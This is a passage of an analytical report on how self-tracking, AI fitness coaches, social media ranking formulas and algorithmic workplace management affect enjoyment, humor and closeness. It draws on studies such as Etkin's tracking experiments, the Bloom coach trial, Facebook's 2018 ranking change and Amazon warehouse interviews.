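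Etkin's explanation is that counting draws attention to output, so a pleasant activity starts to feel like work. The experiment with 310 readers tests this most directly. Tracking made reading less enjoyable for people who had been told it was fun and for people who had been told nothing about it, but not for people who already thought of it as educational. To check whether any distraction would have the same effect, Etkin asked some readers to remember an eight-digit number instead. They read less but didn't enjoy it less.

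If Etkin is right, tracking does the most damage to play, because people play for its own sake. It would do little damage to someone who walks on a doctor's orders. In the walking experiments, step counts rose while enjoyment fell, so a system that relied on step counts could record an improvement when people were enjoying themselves less. In one experiment, people also ended the day less satisfied, which might show up if they were asked a general question about their wellbeing.

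Tracking reduced enjoyment even when people chose it. In the first walking experiment, all but four of the people who could wear a pedometer chose to, and they enjoyed their walks less than the comparison group. In the second, 71 percent of those who could check the display as they liked said they looked at it regularly.

These findings concern simple tracking, without a coach or advice. An AI coach might strengthen the effect, since it comments on the count as well as displaying it, or weaken it by talking about how a walk felt. Etkin's experiments don't show which is more likely. They also covered only a few minutes or a single day, so they don't show whether the effect fades as people get used to a device.

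### Objections from behavior analysts

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Flora and Brown (2021) object to Etkin's conclusions. They work in behavior analysis, a branch of psychology that depends on measuring what people do, and point out that the field would face an ethical problem if measurement made people enjoy their activities less.

Flora and Brown first object that Etkin paid the participants, which suggests that the tasks weren't very interesting in themselves. The payment can't explain the results, because the people without tracking were paid too, but it does limit how far the results apply. Flora and Brown also note that nearly all the ratings of enjoyment and interest were close to the middle of the scale, so the experiments tested only mildly pleasant activities, and tracking might affect a lifelong passion differently.

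They also object that the effects were small compared with the differences between people. In several of the experiments, the gap between the groups was less than half the standard deviation within each group. If enjoyment follows a bell curve, a gap of half a standard deviation would mean that a randomly chosen person without tracking enjoys the activity more than a randomly chosen person with tracking about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if tracking had no effect. The objection is a fair warning against applying the average to everyone, but an effect of this size could still matter if millions of people wear trackers every day.

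Flora and Brown then surveyed 34 keen cyclists, 16 at a training camp in Mallorca and 18 in a triathlon club in Ohio. All but two used a bike computer, which shows data such as speed, distance and heart rate. When asked whether the computer made cycling more enjoyable, the Ohio group averaged 6.0 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, and the Mallorca group averaged 4.93. Both groups rated their enjoyment of cycling itself above 6.5.

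The survey is good evidence that people can track an activity for years and still enjoy it greatly, which counts against the view that tracking always ruins an activity. It is poor evidence about the average effect of tracking because it had no comparison group, and people who had quit cycling because tracking made it less fun would not have been at a training camp in Mallorca. The cyclists also reported what they believed the computer did for them, whereas Etkin compared people who had tracking with people who didn't.

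This disagreement reflects a longer-running dispute over whether rewards weaken intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. In a typical experiment, researchers pay some people to do an enjoyable puzzle, then stop paying them and measure how long they keep doing it in their free time. A 1999 meta-analysis by the psychologists Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 such experiments. Rewards that depended on doing, finishing or doing well at a task reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. These rewards had smaller effects on how interesting people said the task was. Praise, however, raised later motivation by about 0.3 standard deviations.

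Flora and Brown side with researchers whose reviews of the evidence concluded that rewards can increase interest and enjoyment, and perhaps creativity if creativity is what earns the reward. Researchers disagree partly about which experiments to group together. The finding about praise may matter most for health trackers. A message congratulating someone on a good week is closer to praise than to payment, while an insurance discount for walking 10,000 steps a day is a payment. A tracker could therefore strengthen or weaken someone's motivation depending on how the company rewards the score.

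### Wider effects of tracking and anxiety about sleep

Studies that look beyond the tracked activity are more favorable to trackers. Jain, Pradhan and colleagues, in *Self‐quantification and consumer well‐being*, combined 88 studies with 42,102 respondents and found that wellbeing was higher with self-tracking overall. The benefit was larger for people with more tracking experience and for those who shared their data. Tracking also had a negative effect through body image and self-esteem, but this only partly offset the benefit.

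The wellbeing measures in these studies include life satisfaction, mood and perceived quality of life. As the dinner example showed, such measures can stay steady or rise while one part of life gets worse. The meta-analysis is therefore compatible with Etkin's result. Someone may enjoy each walk slightly less but feel better about their life because they walk more.

*Living by the numbers*, another study favorable to tracking, reports two online experiments about fitness and carbon footprints with 331 participants. Data about their own behavior increased how motivated they expected to be. Expected motivation is different from enjoyment, though, and Etkin's participants did more of an activity while enjoying it less.

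Sleep scores raise a different worry, because people can't sleep better by trying harder and anxiety about sleep can keep them awake. In 2017, the sleep researcher Kelly Baron and colleagues coined the term "orthosomnia" for an unhealthy preoccupation with perfect sleep data. They described three patients, which is enough to show that the problem exists but not to estimate how common it is.

A 2018 experiment by Dimitri Gavriloff and colleagues offers better evidence about cause and effect. They gave people with insomnia false feedback from a wearable device, randomly telling some that they had slept well and others that they had slept badly. Those told they had slept badly reported worse mood and more sleepiness during the day. A low score could therefore spoil the morning after a late dinner even if the sleep was fine, and a mistakenly high score might improve it, at least for someone who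 already sleeps badly.

Research on ordinary users is mixed. Jain and colleagues' review includes a study by Attié and Meyer-Waarden in which young people reported lower wellbeing after using sleep apps than before. Another, by Jakowski, found no significant difference in sleep quality or daytime sleepiness between people who used sleep apps and people who didn't. In the first study, something else that changed over the same period could have caused the drop. In the second, bad sleepers may have been more likely to download an app, which could hide a benefit. Neither study tested an AI coach. A coach could calm someone after a bad night, or make them worry more by bringing up their sleep every morning.

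### Value capture and the use of points in games

In Etkin's experiments, people enjoyed an activity less but may have cared about the same things as before. Nguyen's idea of value capture concerns a change in what people care about. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle and perhaps hard to put into words. They then enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, often as a number, and come to base their decisions on that version instead.

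The person with the dog might value their walks for the exercise, the fresh air and the dog's obvious delight. Their watch gives them a pace. The pace has captured their values if they start leaving the dog at home because a slow walk now feels like a failure, but not if they leave the dog at home once a week because they really want to get fitter.

Value capture is hard to detect by asking people how satisfied they are, because it doesn't necessarily lower enjoyment. Someone who has come to judge walks by their pace may be delighted with a fast one and rate it highly.

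Nguyen argues that numbers have an unfair advantage in our thinking because they are clear and easy to justify to other people. For example, "I took 12,000 steps" sounds more impressive than "the dog had a nice time". He worries in particular about autonomy, because working out exactly what we care about is an important part of running our own lives. In value capture, we leave this to an institution that designed its number for everyone.

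One reply is that people often use a simple number knowingly. "Be healthier" is vague and easy to put off, while a target of 8,000 steps a day may get someone out of the house. This isn't value capture as long as they would drop the target when it stopped helping. Nguyen's account explains how value capture works, but doesn't establish how many tracker users experience it.

Games are full of numbers and remain fun, despite the risks of scoring. To explain why, Nguyen first distinguishes achievement play, in which people play because winning matters to them, from striving play, in which they take on the goal of winning for a while because they want the struggle. A striving player tries hard to win a chess game but may prefer a close loss to an easy victory. Party games like Twister show that people do play this way. The funniest part is when everyone falls over, but it is funny only if they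 were really trying to stay up.

In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scoring systems can make games so absorbing and yet make other activities lifeless. A large part of the answer is that players choose a game, care intensely about its points for an hour and then stop caring. A good designer also chooses scoring rules that make the activity enjoyable. Institutions choose metrics for other reasons, such as comparing large numbers of people, which requires ignoring most of what makes each case different. Their metrics also tend to stay in place, so people have no natural point at which to stop and ask whether pursuing them was worthwhile.

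A tracker's number can work either way. Friends who compete to take the most steps on a Saturday can forget the result by Sunday, and the contest may give them plenty to joke about, but a sleep score arrives every morning for as long as someone wears the device. This difference might also help explain why Etkin and the cyclists reached such different conclusions. A bike computer adds to the struggle by giving a rider a previous time to beat on a hill, while a count of colored shapes adds very little because coloring simple shapes is not a challenge. Neither Etkin nor Flora and Brown tested this explanation.

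People also seem reluctant to quantify some parts of life. In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024) found that people prefer to quantify behavior they consider important, controllable and less private, based on surveys, experiments and online data with 8,101 observations or participants in all. Sex and confiding in a friend are private, and making people laugh is hard to control. If few people want scores for these activities, value capture is less likely to affect them directly. But the activities will also be missing from the data a coach uses, so sleep and exercise can still displace them when time is short.

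### What happened to enjoyment with an AI coach

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant trial of an AI coach, conducted at Stanford University. The Bloom phone app encourages physical activity through weekly plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grows as the user completes workouts. Its language-model coach, a cartoon bee named Beebo, helps users make and change their plans. The researchers randomly assigned 26 people to the full app and 28 to a version without the language model, and followed them for four weeks.

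All the participants had already worn an Apple Watch regularly for at least three months, and both versions of the app tracked their activity. The trial therefore tests what a coach adds to tracking and can't show whether tracking itself reduces enjoyment.

Before and after the trial, participants rated how enjoyable and appealing they found exercise. On a five-point scale, the average rose by 0.3 points with the coach and 0.2 without it. That difference is tiny, and the researchers did not test the survey results for statistical significance because they had asked many questions without firm predictions. The coach's clearest advantage was in strengthening people's belief that their current activity was good for their health. That belief rose by 1.2 points with the coach and 0.8 without it.

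The interviews were more encouraging. Some people with the coach said they enjoyed exercise more, and one who had thought that "working out sucks" now looked forward to it. Others were kinder to themselves after missing a workout, and several praised Beebo for being gentle and letting them set the pace. People with the coach also planned more varied exercise, averaging 3.8 kinds of activity a week compared with 2.5 in the other group. The evidence that the coach increased enjoyment therefore comes mainly from the interviews, and liking Beebo probably influenced some of what people said. The survey is better evidence that enjoyment didn't collapse.

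One participant's experience could support either side. They had thought they weren't active enough, and the app made them more confident by helping them see that digging holes in the garden counted as exercise. On Reimer's account of play, they would lose something if they began to garden for the exercise instead of for its own sake, but nothing in the interview suggests that this happened. They may just as plausibly have gardened with less guilt about not being at the gym.

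The design of the coach probably mattered. Jörke and colleagues based Beebo on motivational interviewing, a counseling style that draws out people's own reasons for change instead of giving orders. They also left out leaderboards and competitions, which have had mixed effects on motivation. They contrast this approach with an earlier study of a coach made by WHOOP, a fitness tracker company. Users of that coach had mixed impressions, and most often complained that it was generic and too focused on performance. Some people, however, wanted Beebo to push them harder. AI coaches can be gentle or pushy, so results from one may be a poor guide to another.

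The coach didn't make people more active than the simpler app did. Across both groups, participants walked an average of 1,680 more steps a day than before the trial. With the coach, the increase was 692 steps smaller and activity seemed to decline more slowly over the four weeks, but both differences were statistically inconclusive. Jörke and colleagues suggest that language models may do more for the attitudes that help people keep exercising than for activity in the first month.

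A coach might have reason to protect enjoyment even if its designers care only about exercise, because people tend to keep doing what they enjoy. Making exercise unpleasant may raise this week's step count but lower next year's. Etkin's reading experiments fit this argument, since people who saw a page count were less willing to continue reading afterward. The time horizon may therefore matter as much as the metric, because a system that maximized this week's activity could ignore such losses, while one that maximized activity over several years would have to account for them.

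The argument has limits. A coach could keep people exercising through habit, reminders or fear of breaking a streak, without making the exercise more enjoyable. Four weeks is also too short to show whether the people who enjoyed Bloom kept going. Google's raters judge responses or conversations, so a coach could score well without anyone checking whether its users still liked walking a year later.

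Even an AI coach that optimizes a score over the long term would have a reason to protect only the kinds of enjoyment that keep the score up. It might learn not to interfere with someone's dog walks, because a person who enjoys them is likely to go out every day.

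## Feeds ranked for satisfaction and meaningful interaction

The software behind a social media feed chooses what users see next, while a health coaching app can only suggest things like a walk. Optimization is therefore stronger in a feed, at least for what appears on the screen. People open feeds partly to laugh and partly to keep up with friends, so changing the ranking could affect both humor and intimacy. Companies have also run much larger experiments on feeds than anyone has run on AI coaches.

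### How software puts posts in order

When someone opens a feed, the software collects candidate posts and predicts how likely that person is to react to each one in various ways. It combines the predictions into a score and shows the posts with the highest scores first. In simplified form:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this post, and the company chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and so on. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a weighted sum like this as the typical core of a ranking system, and adds that the full formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. The review draws on leaked documents, published research and a workshop with people from seven large platforms.

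A company can include terms that don't predict a reaction, such as a quality score. This score rates the post itself, for example on how informative it is or how much it resembles clickbait, and is the same for every viewer. Paid raters may assign it, or a model may learn to imitate their ratings.

In an item-level survey, a platform asks users a question about one piece of content, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Only a small random sample of users see the question, so the platform trains a model on their answers to predict what any user would say about any post. The predicted answer has its own weight in the sum used to rank posts, as a predicted click does. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys this way.

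In a hypothetical example, a feed can show one of two posts first. One is a funny clip from a stranger. The models predict a 20 percent chance that the user will like it, a 1 percent chance that they will comment on it, a 40 percent chance that they would call it worth their time, and a 70 percent chance that they would call it funny. The other is a friend's post about a new job, with a 10 percent chance of a like, a 3 percent chance of a comment, a 60 percent chance that the user would call it worth their time, and a 10 percent chance that they would call it funny.

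| How the company sets the score | Funny clip | Friend's post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and comments count 1 each | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Likes count 1, comments 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Likes count 1, comments 30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Likes, comments and "worth your time" count 1 each | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Likes, comments and "funny" count 1 each | 0.91 | 0.23 |

The user's tastes are the same in every row. The clip ranks first unless a comment counts for more than five likes. Adding a survey question can put either post first, depending on what the company asks.

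In the twenty-hour example, a score that added up hours led to a week with no play, but posts vary more than hours do. A clip good enough to have a 60 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a comment would score 1.50 in the third row and rank above the friend's post. Heavier weights on comments should therefore remove some funny clips from a feed, but not all of them. The mildly amusing ones would go first, along with any that make people laugh but give them nothing to say.

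A company can also pursue a metric without putting it in the ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues describe three levels of goals above the formula's weights. Engineers decide whether to launch a change after experiments that typically last one or two weeks, teams compare their work with a holdout group over six to twelve months, and the company follows figures such as daily users and revenue. A platform could sincerely adopt satisfaction as a company goal while its engineers still judged each change by two weeks of clicks.

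### Facebook's two changes

Facebook's shift to "meaningful social interactions" is the best-documented case of a platform changing what its feed optimizes for to improve wellbeing. The shift happened in two steps, which some accounts treat as one.

Facebook's first step, in late 2017, was to show fewer viral videos (Facebook, 2018). The change cut time on the site by about 5 percent, or 50 million hours a day. The site had 1.4 billion daily users, so the average user spent about two minutes less on it each day, out of roughly 43. On the *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that watching video was too often "just a passive experience".

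The second step came on January 11, 2018, when Facebook announced a new ranking for the News Feed, its main list of posts. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the ranking would prioritize posts that start conversations between people. Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, attributed the lost 50 million hours to this ranking, but Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* shows that the loss occurred in the quarter before the announcement.

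According to Fortune (2018), Zuckerberg defended the new ranking by saying that the growth of news articles and marketing was "crowding out the personal moments that lead us to connect". On this view, a feed tuned for engagement had already displaced closeness, and the new target would bring it back. Quartz reported that he also told investors that helping people connect mattered more than maximizing their time on the site.

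This argument was about news and marketing, not jokes. But the earlier cut was to viral videos, and Zuckerberg introduced the company's plans for 2018 by saying Facebook should be more than "just fun to use". He presented the site as already amusing but lacking connection. If amusement and connection compete for the same two minutes, a company that wants more connection may well reduce amusement to get it.

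However, the number of hours doesn't show whether users laughed less after the change. Many viral videos are funny, but others show recipes, rescues or a stranger shouting at a cashier. Much of the humor on a social network also comes from other posts, such as a friend's caption or a running joke in a group, so users might have laughed just as much at jokes from people they knew.

### How many points a laugh was worth

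The clearest account of the new formula is Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 report from CNN Business based on internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed. For the first half of 2018, Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
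| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* also gives the value of an emoji reaction as five points, and dates it to 2017. One of the emojis was "haha", so Facebook counted a "haha" as much as five likes, which is evidence that its formula gave humor some weight.

A comment needed at least five different tokens (roughly, words) to count as significant. "Congratulations on the new job, Sam" would qualify, but "lol" would not. Friends often joke in very short replies, so the rule probably undercounted their banter, though it also kept people from earning 30 points with a single letter.

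Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for the closeness of the two people. Members of the same group got 0.5 and complete strangers 0.3. In the invented example, say the user has a 12 percent chance of giving the clip a "haha" and a 1 percent chance of giving one to the friend's post. With likes at 1, emojis at 5 and comments at 30, the clip scores 1.10 and the friend's post 1.05 before this adjustment, so the "haha" reactions move the clip back above the friend's post. If the clip comes from a stranger, its score falls to 0.33 and the friend's post ranks higher. If another close friend had posted the same clip, it would keep its 1.10 and still rank first. Scoring like this mainly disadvantages humor from strangers.

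The company had some basis for its numbers. Metz reports that the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Many also put little value on having their posts reshared, since they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

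But the company also set the points by studying how extra likes and comments affected how many new posts people wrote. A comment that leads someone to post more is useful to a social network whether or not it makes them feel understood. Facebook had a commercial reason to care, because in late 2017 its users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. It built the first version of the metric in just over a month. Jenna Burrell, then research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that the survey seemed quite limited, because the document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a significant amount of research had led to the metric and that the company tested several versions before launch.

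The metric was a proxy for closeness, but it could rise without any closeness, since a long, furious reply to a cousin earned as many points as a long, kind one. In November 2018, an internal analysis found that posts linking to BuzzFeed or any of 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when they drew more negative comments. Political parties in several European countries complained that the new ranking rewarded provocation. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent. The parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own behavior, but the company's analysis is consistent with their complaint.

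### Whether users were more satisfied or better off

Facebook tested the new ranking against a holdout group, and Cunningham and colleagues collected the results from leaked documents. In a 2018 test, the new ranking increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. If a fifth of users had reported that level before, the increase would be one more person in every thousand.

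Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people to compare those who had the new ranking with a group held back from it for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. A later document reported small or statistically inconclusive effects on whether people found their feed relevant and whether it showed them the people important to them. The last result is the most surprising, because the purpose of the change was to show people their friends and family.

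These results are evidence against a large effect on the average user, good or bad. They are weaker evidence about humor and intimacy, since a gain in closeness could have offset a loss of fun. A small average effect is also consistent with a large effect on a minority of users. For example, a 1 percent change overall could be a 10 percent change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest.

Another limitation of the holdout comparison is that people in the holdout group still had friends whose feeds had changed, and those friends might have begun to write different posts. If everyone's friends became chattier or angrier, both groups would have felt it and the comparison wouldn't have shown it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that experiments on individual users don't capture how publishers respond to a new ranking.

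According to an internal Facebook note from November 2019 that Metz describes, the new metric increased the time people spent looking at their feeds during 2018, along with daily users and revenue. Zuckerberg had predicted that people would spend less time on the site. The metric was, after all, still a weighted count of likes, comments and shares.

Facebook also brought back some video. In April 2018, it found that the new ranking was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. The note suggested making up the loss by recommending more video. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it combined meaningful interaction with what it called "appropriate amounts of video".

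If those videos were funny, then by trying to keep its users, the company protected some humor that the formula gave little weight. But the note doesn't establish that humor was what users in India had missed.

### Asking people whether a post was funny

Some platforms measure humor directly. In 2021, Instagram said that it asked people whether they found a particular reel, or short video, "entertaining or funny", and that it predicted their answers when ranking other reels. Cunningham and colleagues list "funny" among the qualities item-level surveys ask about. They also report that Facebook has used professional raters to score how well content informs, connects and entertains. A platform's definition of quality can therefore include both closeness and amusement.

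This is strong evidence that a feed can take account of humor. Humor is probably the easiest of the three hard-to-measure goods for a platform to ask about, because a single post can be funny by itself. A question about one post reveals much less about a ten-year friendship.

Predicting the answers is harder. One platform reported that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers to surveys about individual items, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of all answers were yes, this could mean that people said yes to 60 percent of the posts in the half the models ranked higher and 40 percent in the other half. That is better than chance, but it would be a poor way to choose jokes for a particular person.

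A weak prediction can still help a platform with thousands of posts to choose from. If predictions and ratings both follow a bell curve, the top 1 percent of posts by prediction would be rated about half a standard deviation above average. The figure of 0.2 covers surveys in general, not just questions about humor, and some models do better. Several platforms said accuracy varied by subject, for instance between cats and politics.

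Humor may be especially hard to predict because it depends so much on the audience. One person's favorite comedian can bore another, so a quality score that is the same for every viewer works badly for jokes. Even a "haha" reaction can be ambiguous. CrowdTangle, a tool that tracks popular posts, had a help page called *Ranking by Facebook Reactions* that suggested giving weight to "haha" reactions to find the funniest video of the week. But according to an internal Facebook note from 2019 cited by Metz, people in Myanmar saw a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. A system that maximized "haha" reactions could therefore promote posts that people mocked.

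The wording of a survey question matters too. Several workshop participants said that users rarely give less than 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. A mildly amusing clip and the funniest thing someone has seen all month might get the same answer. YouTube has addressed this by offering mostly favorable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", which gives users more room to record delight.

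Other questions may put jokes at a disadvantage. Facebook has asked users whether a kind of post is "good for the world", partly to support models that rank harmful content lower in the feed. Many people would presumably hesitate to say that a video of a cat falling off a shelf is good for the world, even if it had just cheered them up. Participants found that people often answer this question quite differently from "Do you like this post?"

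Ranking for quality can have similar side effects. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. So viewers as a whole didn't miss the videos enough to leave, and may have preferred what replaced them. But some good comedy is trashy, and viewing time doesn't measure whether people laughed less.

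Ranking could also push jokes down in the comments. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, the company moves comments down when it predicts that they are spam, abuse or a breach of its rules, using signals that include sexual content and bullying. Removing real abuse makes a thread much friendlier, but the same signals could also catch affectionate insults between old friends, which may be hard for a model to recognize without information about their history.

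### Five alternative rankings over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test of feeds designed to do people good. The researchers recruited 9,386 people in the United States who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, and had them install a browser extension. From September 2024 to February 2025, which included the presidential election, the extension left some people's feeds unchanged and gave others one of five alternative rankings.

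The researchers mainly wanted to reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties, not to raise a wellbeing score. But their experiment is relevant because they used AI models to select posts for qualities such as compassion and then checked how people felt. In the table, a minus sign means less polarization or a worse reported experience. An asterisk marks differences that would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time if the ranking had no effect.

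| Ranking | What it changed | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with politically surprising ones | −0.020 | −0.064* |
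| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that both parties should find valuable | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added news from reliable sources, up to 15 percent of posts | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The combined effects are very small. A drop of 0.038 SD means that a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would report a better experience than someone with a normal feed about 49 percent of the time, instead of 50. The researchers couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the effects might be larger if a platform made the same changes everywhere.

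Stray and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing (−0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about ±0.04). Participants reported on a standard questionnaire how often they had felt cheerful, calm and active, how often they had woken up rested, and how often their daily lives had been full of things that interested them. Laughing more might make someone feel more cheerful, but no item covers play, jokes or other people.

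The measure of experience comes closer to the three goods. For each platform, participants answered four questions about the previous two weeks:

- whether they had experienced a meaningful connection with others
- whether they had seen or experienced something that affected them negatively
- whether they had learned something useful or important
- whether they had seen content that they considered bad for the world

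The connection question is about closeness, but none of the four questions is about fun. Participants would have had no direct way to report that an altered feed contained half as many jokes. The researchers had planned to report meaningful connection as a separate outcome, but they combined it with the other questions because all four came from the same questionnaire. The published result therefore doesn't show whether connection rose or fell.

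The drop in reported experience came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and unwelcome opinions may have upset people, or that the new posts displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

A loss of humor is another possible explanation, at least for Challenging Stereotypes. That ranking used a language model to rate every post it might insert, and rejected those rated too frivolous. It also screened out sarcasm on X and Facebook and satire on Reddit. The Reddit filter was reasonable, since satire there is often clear only to members of the community it came from. Some of the political posts that the ranking removed were presumably jokes, so users may have lost some satire without getting any in return. But Add News reduced reported experience just as much without removing any posts, so missing jokes are unlikely to be the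 main cause.

The two rankings that favored "bridging" posts were more encouraging for intimacy. They rewarded personal stories, compassion, respect and signs of shared interests, which resemble the disclosure and responsiveness in Reis and Shaver's account. Neither made people's reported experience significantly worse. The researchers had also planned to demote posts that a model labeled as flirtation, profanity or sexually explicit, but dropped all three labels because they caught too many constructive posts. With those labels, the ranking would have demoted some harmless flirting.

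### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A platform can also try to improve wellbeing by adding a helpful message without changing the rest of its ranking formula. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied one such campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps. For about a week in spring 2022, the app promoted short clips in which 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, warmly told viewers it was late and time to sleep.

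The app assigned users to the campaign at random. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed bonus to the reminder clips' scores for users in the campaign, until one clip had appeared in their feed. Every other video kept its usual score, which depended on predictions of how long the user would watch and whether they would like or share it. The researchers compared 100,000 users in the campaign with 100,000 outside it.

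Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign, and total use by 2.18 percent. These averages include the large majority of users in the campaign who never saw a reminder. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use almost doubled among people who saw one because of the bonus. Eight weeks later, long after the bonus had ended, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher among users in the campaign.

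Their explanation is that the reminders gave the ranking system new information about users' tastes. Some people liked celebrity videos more than the system had predicted, but it had rarely shown them any, so it had little data to correct the prediction. Once they watched a reminder to the end, the system began to recommend more entertainment of a similar kind. The changes in people's feeds fit this explanation. Videos about games took up about 4 percent more of the feed than they otherwise would have, and anime and sports also took up more, while books, cars and news took up less. The categories that grew most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos already watched.

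During the campaign, the app still ranked videos for engagement and used the reminder as another source of information about what would keep people watching, so the campaign did not test a feed that optimizes sleep. A feed that gave real weight to sleep would have needed a term that lowered the score of absorbing videos at 3 a.m. This might have taken away some of users' late-night fun, the same trade-off the sleep app made on Thursdays.

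Comedy made up about 5 percent of recommendations both with and without the campaign. Since total viewing went up, people probably watched slightly more comedy. The effect on play is less clear, because watching someone else's game is different from playing one. The researchers didn't record what people would otherwise have done in those hours, such as sleeping, lying awake or talking to someone next to them.

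## Workplaces run by algorithm: jokes, games and breaks

People can close a feed or hide an AI coach, but they may lose a bonus or a job if they ignore the software that runs their workplace. This makes algorithmic management (software that assigns, schedules, monitors or evaluates work in place of a human manager) a hard test for play, humor and intimacy. Most of these systems optimize productivity, such as items packed per hour or minutes per phone call, and only a few optimize a wellbeing metric. If jokes disappear under a productivity target, this suggests how strong optimization can harm something valuable that its target leaves out. But a system designed to make employees happier might encourage the same jokes.

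### How a conversation becomes lost time

In Amazon's American warehouses, workers scan their badges and then the barcode of nearly every item and shelf they handle. Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, explain that the software turns these scans into a "rate", the number of items a worker handles per hour. Workers said the standard for newly hired pickers, who fetch items from shelves, was more than 200 an hour and rose to 420 in peak season. A one-minute chat takes as long as picking about three items at 200 an hour, or seven at 420.

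The software also records the time between scans. After a few minutes without one, it logs "time off task", which the worker has to explain to a manager. One worker said more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal. Another said break time is included in the rate, so anyone who rests for 15 minutes has to work faster afterward. At 200 items an hour, that means making up 50 items.

Software can also keep coworkers apart without shortening their breaks. Suppose each person on a call center team of twelve gets a 15-minute break. If they all go together, nobody on the team answers the phone during that time. If the software staggers the breaks over three hours, eleven people are always available. Callers wait less, but nobody has coffee with a teammate, and a record of break minutes would not show the difference.

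Efficient scheduling can remove waiting time too. Cameron's *"Making Out" While Driving* cites a researcher who drove a taxi and waited in lines up to four hours long at New York's Kennedy airport, where drivers talked shop, ate and played cards. Ride-hailing apps match drivers with customers within seconds, and Cameron writes that their drivers lack a place to gather. But a driver who earns money only by carrying passengers might prefer a few more fares to four hours of cards.

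### A stolen banana

Workers used jokes to get through dull jobs long before software managed them. The classic study is sociologist Donald Roy's "Banana Time" (1959), reprinted in an anthology as Roy (1990), *Time and job satisfaction*. The factory workers he studied repeated very simple operations for extra-long days, six days a week, and struggled against what he called a "beast of monotony". In one running joke, a worker stole a banana from a colleague's lunch box and called out "Banana time!" to start a break.

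The joke took little time from production, but it depended on people working close together and stopping at the same moment. Software that staggers breaks or keeps workers at separate stations could end a joke like this without anyone banning it, and the loss would not appear in a count of finished pieces.

### Less talk and less help

Something like this seems to have happened at Amazon. Cheon and Erickson, of Syracuse University, followed three online forums for warehouse workers over two years and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses. Workers rarely exchanged tips with colleagues, because the pace was fast and most workstations were isolated, so they asked strangers online instead. One woman who had helped run a picking team said that on busy days she would send someone picking for ten hours and "forget to even say hi to them".

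Cheon and Erickson recruited the workers from the forums, so their sample may overrepresent people who look for company online. They also point out that conventional warehouses often had rules against talking. Tracking devices probably make such rules easier to enforce, but the interviews can't show how much workers would have talked without the devices.

*Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) reports similar complaints from call centers. It draws on interviews in 2022 and early 2023 with 22 workers in Britain, at BT and Teleperformance, and 12 in Greece, at Teleperformance. A BT worker said that advisers used to get two paid breaks and now got none. Managers in Greece used performance data to make league tables, which one worker said took away "the feeling of togetherness". Another said he had no relationship with his coworkers, and had one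 with his supervisor only because he had to.

One BT employee remembered the company as a family when he joined 42 years earlier. He said managers now tried unsuccessfully to make up for poor conditions with activities such as three-legged races around the car park. The company could easily have counted these races as fun in a report.

Many things besides software can change in 42 years. The researchers also found many of the BT workers through trade union contacts, so unhappy employees may have been more likely to take part. The workers mostly blamed managers and the business model. They said a lenient supervisor might ignore small lapses that a strict one would punish using the same data. How much joking survives may therefore depend as much on the supervisor as on the software.

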